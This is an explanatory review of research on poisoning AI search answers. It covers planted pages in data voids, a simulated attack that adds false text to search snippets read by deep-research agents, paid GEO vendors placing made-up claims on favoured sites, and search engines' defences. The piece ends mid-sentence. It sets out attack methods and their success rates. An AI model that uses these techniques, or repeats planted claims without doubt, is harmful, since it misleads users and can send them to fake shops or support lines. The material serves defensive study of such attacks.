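An audit of existing propaganda can't easily separate the effect of a gap from the effect of efforts to fill it, because the researchers control neither. Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi controlled both by creating 56 gaps and publishing exactly one page in each.

The researchers began with 90 invented claims in business, health, law, politics and technology, written to fit the five types. They then asked ChatGPT for everything it could find on each claim, and dropped those that already had coverage or might cause harm. One remaining claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. Another defined "algorithmic sanctuary zones", a term the researchers had made up, as places without sensors or tracking. ChatGPT wrote the pages, which were 700–1,000 words long and included invented names and facts that the team could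 later look for in answers. None of the pages contained hidden instructions.

The pages had three levels of visibility. Twenty went on an established website, more than six years old, that Google indexed automatically. Another 21 went on new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand, and 15 went on new sites that they left for search engines to find. Before publishing any pages, the researchers asked ChatGPT 23 of the questions. It rejected the claim in 17 cases and related it to a real concept in the other six.

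Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each void in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone, collecting 504 responses. They counted a response as a success if it cited the planted page, used its content without a link, or only listed it among the sources. By that measure, 156 responses (31%) were successes. The rate was 42.3% for pages with medium or high visibility.

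| Model | High visibility | Medium visibility | Low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |
| All three | 56% | 29% | 0% |

These are high rates for one page with no campaign behind it. But the last column shows that a gap in coverage is not enough, because search engines also have to find the page. The medium- and low-visibility pages were on the same kind of new site and differed mainly in whether the researchers had submitted them to Google.

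Voids also don't stay empty once several people want to fill them. In 2004, a company announced a contest to reach the top of Google's results for "nigritude ultramarine", a phrase that appeared nowhere on the web. Search consultants filled the void with pages. According to Nieman Lab, the blogger Anil Dash won by writing a single post and asking his readers to link to it. His post was still first 15 years later.

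Some of the Abu Dhabi voids were much easier to exploit than others. A claim that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were political branding appeared in all nine responses about it, while a claim that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside appeared in none. Both pages were on the established site. After accounting for visibility, type, model and the other factors they varied, Guerra and colleagues attributed about 37% of the remaining variation to differences between individual voids. Breaking-news claims appeared most often and claims tied to problematic queries least often, perhaps because a conspiratorial question makes a model more cautious.

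Users could do little to protect themselves by asking skeptically or switching models. The planted page appeared in 34% of responses to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to skeptical ones, and the three models had similar overall rates. Adding more of the page's vocabulary to the neutral questions raised the rate from 31% to 39%, which suggests that a manipulator gains by teaching people what to search for.

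Only 40 of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page (26.8%) expressed any doubt about it. Skeptical questions drew a warning 41% of the time, compared with 16% for neutral ones, so the people most likely to get a warning were those who already had doubts. Counting only answers that cited or used the planted content without a caveat lowers the success rate from 31% to 22%, which is a better estimate of how often a reader might be misled.

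Even that figure applies only to people who have already encountered the planted phrase or claim. Every question included it, on the assumption that somebody had prompted the user to look it up. Someone who asks generally how offices protect privacy would probably never see the phrase "algorithmic sanctuary zone" in the answer.

The experiment also doesn't settle the main dispute, because it had no comparison group of well-covered topics. Its 31% result shows that one page can succeed in a void, but not that the void was the reason. One claim did involve a heavily covered story, the Epstein case, and appeared in one of nine responses, but a single example proves little. There is also evidence that a void isn't always necessary. PoisonedRAG's planted texts succeeded in collections from which the same system had answered most questions correctly before the attack. Guerra and colleagues explain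 that a fair comparison would have to hold the topic constant and vary how well the web covers it, and that planting falsehoods among good information on a subject such as vaccines would raise ethical problems.

The study also tested only one page per void, so it didn't measure the effect of adding more. For that reason, the researchers regard their rates as a lower bound. They could rule out that the choice of model, the tone of the question, or the page features that GEO guides recommend doubled or halved the odds of success, but they couldn't rule out smaller effects. Their visibility levels combine a site's age, links, hosting and indexing, so they can't attribute the gap between 56% and 29% to any one of these factors.

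### Hot dogs and handbags

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, gave a memorable demonstration of a void. After a tip that a single blog post could change what chatbots tell people, he wrote one on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, including results from a contest in South Dakota. He said in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that the site doesn't get much traffic. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the work took about 20 minutes and that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini still described him as a talented hot dog eater.

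Germain's article succeeded without a network of copies behind it, which counts against the idea that volume is necessary. Its topic was also close to a perfect void, since Gizmodo found that Google's record of search interest in it was a flat line. This limits the harm, because voids often exist because nobody is asking about the subject, so few people would see a false answer. Alyukov and colleagues make the same point about propaganda: a user has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject, and the chatbot's safeguards then have to fail.

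The danger is greater when reliable information disappears while people are still looking for it. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration in January 2026. The larger chain Next absorbed the business, and the official Russell & Bromley website disappeared. People kept searching for the name, as they do with an outdated term, but these people wanted to buy something, and scammers set up imitation shops. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended some of these shops to a user who asked for the brand's popular bags.

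In November 2026, the company Podqi ran a broader test of fake shops, and smaller brands fared worst. The void view predicts this, because fewer independent pages confirm where a small brand really sells its goods. But small brands' own websites also tend to be less prominent, so search ranking could explain the result equally well.

Fake customer-service numbers are harder to explain with the void view, because scammers targeted Delta and Lufthansa, which are both well known. A defender can answer that the void lies in a narrower question, such as which number to call about a refund on a particular kind of ticket. That may be true, but if every successful falsehood counts as proof of a void, no evidence could count against the theory. To test it, researchers have to establish how much reliable material exists before they look at the answers, as the Abu Dhabi team did when it searched for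 each claim before publishing the page.

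## The view that the choice of website matters most

If a chatbot takes much of its material from a small group of websites, a claim's chance of appearing in its answers depends mainly on whether the claim is on one of those sites. On this view, one comment in a Reddit thread that the chatbot already reads is more effective than a hundred articles on a new site, because the thread already ranks well. The commenter doesn't need a large campaign or a subject that nobody else has covered. The choice of website mainly affects P(E), the chance that the page reaches the model.

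This works only if AI search keeps retrieving the same websites and outsiders can post on them. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested both conditions.

### Where the citations go

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search platforms: ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity, and six Chinese services (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen). The questions were split evenly among product recommendations, technical documentation, news, and people's experiences and opinions. About half were in Chinese. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains (site addresses such as reddit.com).

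The 20 most-cited domains received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin, with the other platforms in between. Wenxin gave a fifth of its citations to a single site, Baijiahao, while ChatGPT's top source, Wikipedia, received only 3.2%. The idea that chatbots favor a few sites therefore fits Wenxin much better than ChatGPT. A separate audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), gives similar figures for Western products. The top 25 domains received 30% of ChatGPT's citations, 28% of Gemini's, 32% of Perplexity's and 16% of Copilot's. These are large shares for 25 websites, but more than two-thirds of each product's citations went to other domains.

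The favored sites also differ between platforms. Liu and colleagues compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The average for two platforms' top 20 domains was 0.201, or about seven shared domains. Google AI and Grok were unusually similar, sharing eight of their top ten domains. Someone who wants to influence several chatbots may therefore need a different set of sites for each.

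Some platforms favor their parent company's sites. Baidu owns both Wenxin and Baijiahao, and its sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms. ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of the citations on its chatbot Doubao, and Tencent's received 14.2% on Yuanbao. Grossman and colleagues found a similar tendency at Google, whose AI Overviews cite YouTube and google.com more often than its ordinary results do. This doesn't show that the companies promote their own sites on purpose, since they may just have better access to the content.

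The researchers wrote the questions themselves and asked each one only once per platform, so the exact percentages would probably change with another set of questions. But the concentration persisted within each of the four types of question. The median share for a platform's top 20 domains ranged from 31% for news to 47% for products.

### Who controls the posting

On average, 8.2 of the ten domains that each platform cited most let ordinary users publish. This is a count of sites rather than pages, so a manufacturer's official YouTube video falls into the same category as an ordinary user's.

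In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing sites and to publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen of the sites had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. On 18 of the 22 sites, posts appeared within minutes or with no visible delay. LinkedIn and GitHub required only an email address, and the researchers reached no posting limit on either.

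However, some of the most valuable sites were among the hardest to publish on. Reddit was the top source for both Google AI and Grok, but it requires new users to earn "karma", a score based on other users' votes, and its communities delete many posts. Toutiao, Doubao's top source, requires at least 1,000 followers and a record of readership. Yahoo accepts articles only from media partners. The test did not include Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, though other editors can undo changes. But Zhang and colleagues describe a contributor to the Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles on Russian history and went undetected for more than a decade.

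Liu and colleagues use the term "citation–governance gap" for the mismatch between what AI search cites and who controls posting. A publishing site checks posts against its own rules, which may allow unverified advice or amateur reviews. An AI company chooses which of those posts to present as evidence, but doesn't control who can write them. Even if both do their jobs properly, a false post can still end up in an answer that looks well sourced.

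AI-generated text may already be common on these sites. *Synthetic Sources?* rated 61 of 520 cited Reddit pages (12%) as highly likely to be AI-generated. Such ratings can be wrong, and an AI-generated page may still be accurate, so this figure doesn't measure manipulation.

### Altering one page

Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech examined how deep-research agents respond when somebody adds a false claim to a favored page, which a map of citations can't show. They used 176 questions in 11 clusters, each containing differently worded questions on one topic, such as canceling a Comcast subscription, choosing antivirus software or finding a good brunch.

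They first measured how often the same page came up within a cluster. If Q is the set of questions in the cluster, the recurrence of a page u is

ρ(u) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / (number of questions in Q)

A page has a recurrence of 1 if the agent retrieves it for every question in a cluster. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product-comparison cluster. Each of the three open-source agents retrieved at least one user-generated page for two or more questions in at least ten of the 11 clusters.

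User-generated pages made up 17% of the pages Co-STORM retrieved, 19% of STORM's and 23% of OmniThink's. Most were on Reddit. For commercial agents, the researchers could see only which pages were cited. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% (three of 748) from OpenAI's Deep Research. A Reddit thread therefore had little chance of being cited by OpenAI's agent, although the agent may have read threads it didn't cite. Chen and Koudas found that ordinary ChatGPT search also often retrieved Reddit threads but seldom cited them.

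In the simulated attack, Zhang and colleagues took the user-generated page that each agent had retrieved most often for each cluster and added about 13 words to its search snippet. They did not change the live web, so no real reader or commercial chatbot could see the text.

| Agent | Retrieved the altered page | Cited it | Named the invented product or business | Named it, when the page was retrieved |
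|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the added text, but those figures match the last column, which counts mentions of the invented name only in runs where the altered page reached the agent. Across all runs, about a fifth to just over a third of reports mentioned the name. Altering three pages per cluster instead of one raised the rates to 41% for Co-STORM, 46% for STORM and 33% for OmniThink, so extra pages still helped a little on well-chosen sites.

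These rates are probably higher than an outsider could achieve. The researchers chose their target after watching the same agent research the same questions, but an outsider would have to guess from ordinary searches. No moderator could delete the added words, and the model that wrote the reports, GPT-4o-mini, is now old. The researchers also chose topics on which people value advice from forums. Almost no user-generated pages came up repeatedly for questions about weight-loss supplements, and no agent received the altered page for those questions.

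A second test used 460 more varied questions about medical supplements. The altered content reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of the reports recommended a compound that doesn't exist. One page therefore had much less reach when the questions were less alike, but 10% is still a high rate for health advice. After an early version of the paper appeared, the moderators of a supplement forum on Reddit said that people were already attempting such attacks there, and they changed how they moderated posts.

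### Why different searches reach the same page

The same pages keep appearing even though ChatGPT almost never writes the same set of search queries twice. This is partly because two differently worded queries about canceling Comcast have similar embeddings, and a long thread with dozens of replies will suit both. All three open-source agents also got their Google results through the same supplier, so some overlap between them is likely.

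Searching more can also make a common page harder to avoid. Suppose a thread appears in the results for 15% of the searches on a topic. An agent that searches once has a 15% chance of finding it. If each search is independent, an agent that searches ten times has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.15)^10 ≈ 80%

This is the same formula as for publishing many pages, but with the number of searches in place of the number of pages. Extra searches also bring in more competing material, so the model may be less likely to repeat the claim once it has retrieved the thread. But they don't keep the agent from reading the thread. STORM searched most widely of the three agents and retrieved the altered page most often.

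Sometimes the model chooses which website to search. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded ChatGPT's searches between March and July 2026. In its GPT-5.4 Thinking setting, ChatGPT ran an average of 11.8 queries per answer. It used the "site:" command, which limits a search to a named website, in 25% of its first-round queries and 55% of later ones. A page on any other website can't appear in the results of such a query, however good it is.

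Jiang and colleagues also asked 80 questions 20 times each in two faster settings. Two runs of the same question had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.30 for the pages ChatGPT found and 0.40 for the websites. This is only modest support for the idea that ChatGPT keeps returning to the same sites, because websites will almost always overlap more than pages, since two different pages on one site count as a match. Over 40% of the pages turned up in just one of the 20 runs, but ChatGPT was more likely to cite sources that turned up often. With GPT-5.5, a randomly chosen cited website had appeared more often in the other runs than a randomly chosen uncited one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

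A model's training may also influence which websites it cites. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model to recommend websites without searching, the sites it named accounted for 47% of the citations it later gave on the same question, compared with 25% for sites it had recommended for a different question. Sites covered in the training data may therefore have an advantage that new sites can't quickly match.

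### The website or the page

Chen and Koudas also provide the best evidence against the view. In their home-internet data, only 13% of the variation in the number of citations per page was between websites, and the other 87% was between pages on the same website. In a second set of questions, about software from small companies, the share between websites was 9%. A publisher who posts on a favored site without regard to which page may therefore gain little. The Cornell Tech attack avoided this problem by targeting individual pages that agents already retrieved.

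However, the 13% figure probably understates the importance of the website. The analysis included only pages with at least two citations, on sites with at least two such pages, so it excluded every site that the chatbots never cited. The website could matter much more for whether a page gets a first citation than for how many more it gets.

Differences between websites can also make page features look more effective than they are. Companies that sell GEO often recommend adding a block of frequently asked questions. Across all websites, pages with such a block had 18% more citations than pages without one, but within the same website they had 3% fewer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The blocks are more common on sites that chatbots already cite often. Summary boxes, author details and faster loading also lost their apparent benefit when pages on the same website were compared.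 The feature that held up best was a close match between the questions people asked and the page's title or one of its paragraphs.

### AI search and ordinary search

A high Google ranking is a poor guide to which pages AI search will use. In Chen and Koudas's tests, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were not in Google's top 50 for the same queries. But about half of those pages were from websites that had other pages in the top 50.

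Grossman and colleagues compared Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 7,439 queries in December 2025. Google runs all three, but their sources overlapped very little. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. An earlier comparison, *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), found that fewer than half the links in AI Overviews were among Google's top ten results. Ordinary search engines also differ from each other. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's ordinary results were even less similar to Bing's than to those of AI Overviews or Gemini.

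AI search relies less on popular websites than Google's ordinary results do. Google's first ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in AI Overviews and 32.6% for Gemini's. Both AI products were also less likely to use government and university sites. The sites a chatbot uses most may therefore be ones few people would recognize. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports that when people compare little-known products, AI systems concentrate on a shared set of sources rather than the sites Google ranks highly.

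Wikipedia is an exception to the decline of well-known sites, though its importance varies. According to *Answer Bubbles* (2026), it was the most-cited domain in all three systems tested, appearing for 81% of queries in Google's ordinary results, 49% in ChatGPT's search and 28% in AI Overviews. ChatGPT used more edited reference works and news agencies, while Google's systems used more material from users and communities. The 49% is compatible with Wikipedia's 3.2% share in the Fudan map, which is a percentage of individual citations rather than of queries, and the two teams also asked different questions.

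Some large websites are missing from chatbot answers because their owners have opted out. Grossman and colleagues found 21 major publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that Gemini never cited, even though each appeared in Google's ordinary results for at least 20 queries. All 21 had used a setting that keeps their pages out of Gemini's answers. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had done the same, so Gemini would not cite a false post on any of them. But when reputable publishers opt out, the remaining sites face less competition, which is what supporters of the data-void view worry about.

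### GEO as a business

The GEO trade grew out of a promise that rewording a page would make it more visible in AI answers. *GEO* (Aggarwal et al., 2023; formally published in 2024) reported gains of up to 40%, and the figure became a selling point. However, it measured a page's prominence in an answer after the model had already been given the page. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them. They then measured each source's share of the words in the answer, with later words counting less. Adding quotations raised the rewritten source's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%.

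The model was given all five pages, so the experiment could not show whether rewriting a page helps it to be found. A test on Perplexity had the same limitation, because the researchers uploaded the texts as files. The shares also had to add up to 100%, so one source could gain only if others lost. When the researchers added references to a page, the fifth-ranked source's share rose by 115%, while the first-ranked source's fell by 30%. Among the 45 studies, Martinez found no technique that had a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether search systems find a page.

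Newer chatbots still respond to wording. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and, for each, published six versions of a text about one product, the original and five GEO rewrites. All six were on the same website, so the site could not explain the differences. ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok ranked one method's version first for 66–76% of the brands, compared with 17% by chance. That method had an advantage, since the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve its weaker texts before the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly instead of opening the pages, ranked the same method last on average.

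The researchers gave the chatbots the addresses of the pages, so this experiment, like the original one, tested only what happens after a chatbot has found a page. It also exposed a problem with the popular GEO advice to add statistics. An automated check found that all 80 descriptions rewritten that way contained numbers that the product specifications didn't support.

Vendors now sell more than rewriting. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 of them, five serving English-speaking markets and eight serving China. The English-market vendors advertised starting prices from $29 to $2,500 a month, and the Chinese ones from $280 a year to $1,130 a month. Most offered to monitor chatbot answers about a client and to write or rewrite content. Some also offered to place that content on public platforms, although the paper's text and table differ on whether three or six did. These are the vendors' own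 descriptions, and Liu and colleagues did not check whether the services work.

In one test, researchers paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote a made-up scientific imaging technique. None of the ten AI search platforms had information about it beforehand. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites. Four of those sites were among the favored sources in the Fudan map. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated made-up details from it.

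The vendor could also get past barriers that had stopped the researchers. Four of the posts were on Toutiao, which new accounts can't easily use, and the campaign's accounts had already posted about unrelated businesses. Clients may therefore be paying partly for access to accounts that would take time to build up.

The purchase shows that paying to influence a chatbot's answer can work cheaply and quickly, but a single case on one platform can't show how often it works. It also can't show that the choice of website was the reason, because the vendor published 13 posts instead of one, on a subject with no other coverage. The post Doubao cited was on Sohu, even though four others were on Toutiao, which is Doubao's most-cited source and has the same owner as Doubao.

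## The view that search ranking and better models contain the problem

Someone can accept the evidence that planted claims reach chatbots and still think the danger is small. On this view, search engines keep most bad pages away from the model, many of those that remain have little effect on its answers, and hardly anyone asks the questions on which both safeguards fail. Web search would then correct more errors than it introduces, leaving most users better off than if the chatbot answered from memory.

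The argument adds one term to the formula for P(M). If N is the number of people who ask a question that a planted page could affect, then

people reached = N × P(E) × P(M | E)

Most demonstrations show that P(E) and P(M | E) can both be high for a question the researcher picked. Supporters of the containment view reply that N is tiny for such questions, and that for popular ones, ranking lowers P(E) and good models lower P(M | E).

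### Decades of fighting spam

Google and Microsoft say that their AI answers are protected by the same defences as ordinary search. *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes ranking and safety systems that Google has refined for more than 20 years, including an AI spam filter called SpamBrain. Google says it holds sources to a higher standard on "Your Money or Your Life" topics, such as health.

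Google filters spam on a large scale. In a report under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, Google (2026) counted 38,837,715 automated and 318,012 manual actions against spam in the second half of 2025, affecting 39 million domains. These totals don't measure how much spam got through. Google says it can't compare how many people saw such content before and after it acted, because it doesn't know in advance what users will search for.

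Bing gives websites a "quality and credibility" score, as Microsoft (2026) explains in its report under the code. Bing considers a site's reputation, which is better for a well-known news site than for a new blog, and whether a site that republishes other people's material credits the source. The same ranking applies to Microsoft's AI features. If Microsoft's systems flag an answer in Copilot Search as likely to be misleading, they can withhold it or send the user to ordinary results. Since 2024, Microsoft has also threatened to demote or delist sites that hide instructions to Bing's language models, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024).

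The Pravda network should do badly on most of these criteria, yet Copilot accounted for most of the links to it in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues. The audit predates the period Microsoft's report covers, so the company may have fixed the problem since. Still, a sensible ranking policy does not by itself show that bad pages stay out.

Google has added attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses" to its definition of spam, which Schwartz quotes in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The definition previously covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Search into ranking content highly. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that Google made the change on May 15, 2026, and that it introduced no new prohibitions.

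Several of Google's existing rules cover tactics used in mass-publishing campaigns. They prohibit filling sites with automatically translated copies of other people's content and creating several sites to hide the scale of an operation. The rules cover a single post on a trusted site less well. One prohibits outsiders from publishing on a site mainly to benefit from its ranking, but Google doesn't apply it to forums, comment sections or press-release services. Google also generally assumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its domain, so a false post on a respected site may start with an advantage.

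*How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes a writer who paid about $80 for a press release calling their book on search marketing a bestseller. Hundreds of sites republished it, including Yahoo and the Associated Press. When the consultant Edward Sturm searched for bestselling books on the subject, AI Overviews recommended the book and cited the press release. The general ban on manipulating AI responses may cover this, but Google would first have to recognize the press release as manipulation.

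Asked about such cases, a Google spokesperson told Phan Nay that the company has "robust protections against common forms of manipulation" and described the work as a cat-and-mouse game. The problem can be contained even if new tricks keep appearing, as long as Google stops each one before many people use it. Sturm adds that the threat of libel suits and blacklisting keeps marketers from spreading outright lies. That threat probably has less effect on scammers with fake support lines, who have no brand to protect.

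### Whether searching makes answers more accurate

Web search can supply recent facts and small details that a model lacks or gets wrong. For the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2 to generate them, and 91% in February 2026, after it switched to Gemini 3.

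The improvement came from a new model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of search. Isolating it would require asking one model the same questions with search on and off. Particle.news' *Study Says Google’s AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*, a news summary, allows a rough comparison because it mentions a Google internal test that found Gemini 3 wrong 28% of the time. If Gemini was answering from memory in that test, and the questions were about as hard, then search cut its error rate by roughly two-thirds, from 28% to 9%. Both conditions are uncertain, so the comparison only suggests how much search helps.

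Google rejects Oumi's results. Its spokesperson objected in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) that the study used "one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" full of errors. Wrong answers in the benchmark would probably make the overviews look worse than they are, while a lenient AI grader would make them look better.

Oumi also found that the share of correct answers that readers could not confirm from the linked pages rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder. If Gemini drew those answers from its training, search contributed less to its accuracy. But a planted page would also have had less influence on those answers, which would support the containment view for a different reason.

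### Medical AI Overviews

Health questions are one way to test Google's promise of a higher bar for sources. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 questions to Google between September 16 and 18, 2026. They took the questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for which physicians wrote marking criteria for each question. Google returned an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions. For comparison, the researchers took the first five ordinary results for each question, excluding videos.

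The overviews cited only 44.4% of those ordinary results, even though overviews with citations had 8.5 citations on average. The overviews relied somewhat more on commercial health publishers.

| Website | Share of overview citations | Share of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| Britain's NHS | 1.5% | 3.1% |
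| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Agnoli and colleagues then used an automated scorer to check each page against six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether it had a date, disclosed conflicts of interest, and came from a qualified author or a recognized institution. Google's ordinary results did better than the cited pages on four criteria, with no clear difference on the other two. The largest average difference was 0.19 times the standard deviation of the differences, which is small by the usual convention. Part of the gap may come from comparing Google's five best results with a longer list of citations, which would naturally include some weaker pages.

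On general queries, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found the opposite in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Across 55,393 queries, the domains AI Overviews cited were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. They rated whole domains, whereas Agnoli and colleagues rated individual pages. Together, the two studies suggest that AI Overviews mostly cite respectable sources. They provide less evidence about manipulation, partly because the medical comparison left out user-written threads on Reddit and Quora, which the researchers' software couldn't read properly.

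The medical answers had more serious problems than the sources. They earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness under the physicians' criteria. Most of the lost accuracy points were for missing information, and only 11% were for stated errors. But for 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and in a separate check it agreed with physicians slightly better than they agreed with each other. The researchers didn't grade the ordinary results this way, so the study doesn't show whether a patient reading those five pages would have been better informed.

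The links often failed to support the text. A classifier called HallOumi judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. On 100 statements that people had also judged, it recognized 76.1% of the supported ones (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of the unsupported ones (its specificity). Agnoli and colleagues used these rates to correct for the classifier's mistakes:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

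= (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues found only 11% of claims unsupported, but their queries were simpler and they used a different AI checker.

Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate or complete (the correlation was 0.01). Overviews without any citations scored 40.4% on accuracy and completeness combined, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. This casts some doubt on the claim that retrieval corrects a model's mistakes, at least in medicine. However, the overviews without citations tended to answer longer and riskier questions, so the two groups were not alike, and Gemini may have read pages that it didn't cite. Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that Gemini may write an answer first and then look for links that fit.

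### Questions few people ask

Google often replies to a critical test by saying that people don't search that way. *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company dismissed a child-safety report by Common Sense Media for using "contrived queries that don't reflect how people use Search". After bad answers in May 2024, Liz Reid, then head of Search, blamed misread queries and data voids. According to PPC Land's *Explaining AI Overviews*, she said Google's content policies were violated on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview.

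This defence is partly convincing for planted content, because almost nobody would ask the questions in the Abu Dhabi experiment or Germain's hot-dog demonstration unprompted. Google said in 2025 that it had also limited AI Overviews on searches with little good information, but Germain's post still got into AI Overviews in February 2026.

Fraud is harder to dismiss, because a passenger looking for Delta's phone number is asking an ordinary question. A wrong number may also break no rules on harmful or explicit content, so a low rate of policy violations doesn't show that fraud is rare. Rare questions can also add up to a large audience. If ten people a year ask each of a million different questions, a publisher who influences the answers to a tenth of them could reach a million people a year.

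### Whether better models judge sources better

A better model could recognize that a page is implausible or that its publisher has no expertise, and leave out the page's claims. Google says it trains the model behind AI Mode with reinforcement learning, rewarding statements that are likely to be accurate and that the retrieved material supports. Training for accuracy should help a model resist a false page, but training it to stay close to its sources could make it more likely to repeat a false claim, because the page making the claim also counts as support for it.

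Google also concedes that if the vast majority of web pages on a topic take one perspective, AI Mode's answers may reflect that imbalance, much as the volume view predicts.

The experiments only partly support the idea that better models solve the problem. Some live tests, discussed later, found no effect from planted articles, but in the Abu Dhabi experiment, answers that drew on a planted page usually expressed no doubt about it. Recognizing a dubious website is also a different skill from noticing that several respectable sites have copied the same claim.

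### A small error rate and billions of users

Critics object that even a low error rate produces a huge number of errors in a service as widely used as AI Overviews, which has 2.5 billion monthly users according to Agnoli and colleagues. TechSpot reports more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour. That figure comes from multiplying about 571 million searches an hour (5 trillion a year) by an error rate of one in ten.

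The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview. Xu and colleagues got one for 13.7% of their queries, and Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5%. At Oumi's 9% error rate, those shares give about 7 million and 26 million wrong answers an hour. Even these figures assume that ordinary searches are as hard as the benchmark questions.

Most of the errors are presumably accidental, but planted claims can do harm at a far lower rate. At the lower estimate, Google shows about 78 million overviews an hour, so if one in every million contained a planted claim, such claims would appear in nearly 1,900 overviews a day.

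The best reply is that the number of wrong answers means little without a comparison. What matters is how many people would have been misinformed anyway:

extra wrong answers = number of questions × (error rate with AI − error rate without it)

If people who read ordinary search results come away with a wrong answer 12% of the time, AI answers with a 9% error rate would prevent three errors per 100 questions. The Decoder points out that Oumi's test didn't include this comparison, so it is unknown whether AI answers lead to more or fewer errors than ordinary results.

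This reply is stronger for accidental errors than for manipulation. Accidental errors occur on all kinds of questions, but scammers target the ones where a wrong answer makes them money. AI search could therefore reduce the total number of errors and still send more people to fake support lines.

### The cues on a results page

Another objection, also raised about data voids, is that a fluent answer hides the cues people use to judge a source, such as website names and competing headlines. Links in the answer could restore some of these cues, but Agnoli and colleagues cite Pew Research Center research showing that people rarely check an AI Overview against its sources.

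A defender can reply that the cues never offered much protection. Agnoli and colleagues cite studies with estimates that people look at as few as the first three to five results, and a shortened headline was enough to spread the Sutherland Springs rumor without a chatbot. AI Overviews also leave the ordinary results on the page, although ChatGPT doesn't show such a list by default.

An AI answer can also explain why a source is doubtful, which a list of links can't do, but the Abu Dhabi answers show that this doesn't happen reliably. Microsoft can send people back to ordinary results, but this restores the cues only after its systems have detected a problem. Google's standard notice that AI responses may include mistakes appears under accurate and inaccurate answers alike, so it doesn't help readers tell them apart.

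## Whether more pages or better-placed pages get a claim cited

The four views differ on what a publisher gains by writing 20 posts instead of one, or by putting one post on a better site. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested both choices by publishing real posts and then questioning the ten AI search platforms whose citations they had mapped the month before.

### Two measures of success

Each post contained markers, which were invented names, identifiers or figures that had not appeared in the platforms' answers or in web searches before publication. A marker in a later answer therefore almost certainly came from the posts. The researchers calculated two rates:

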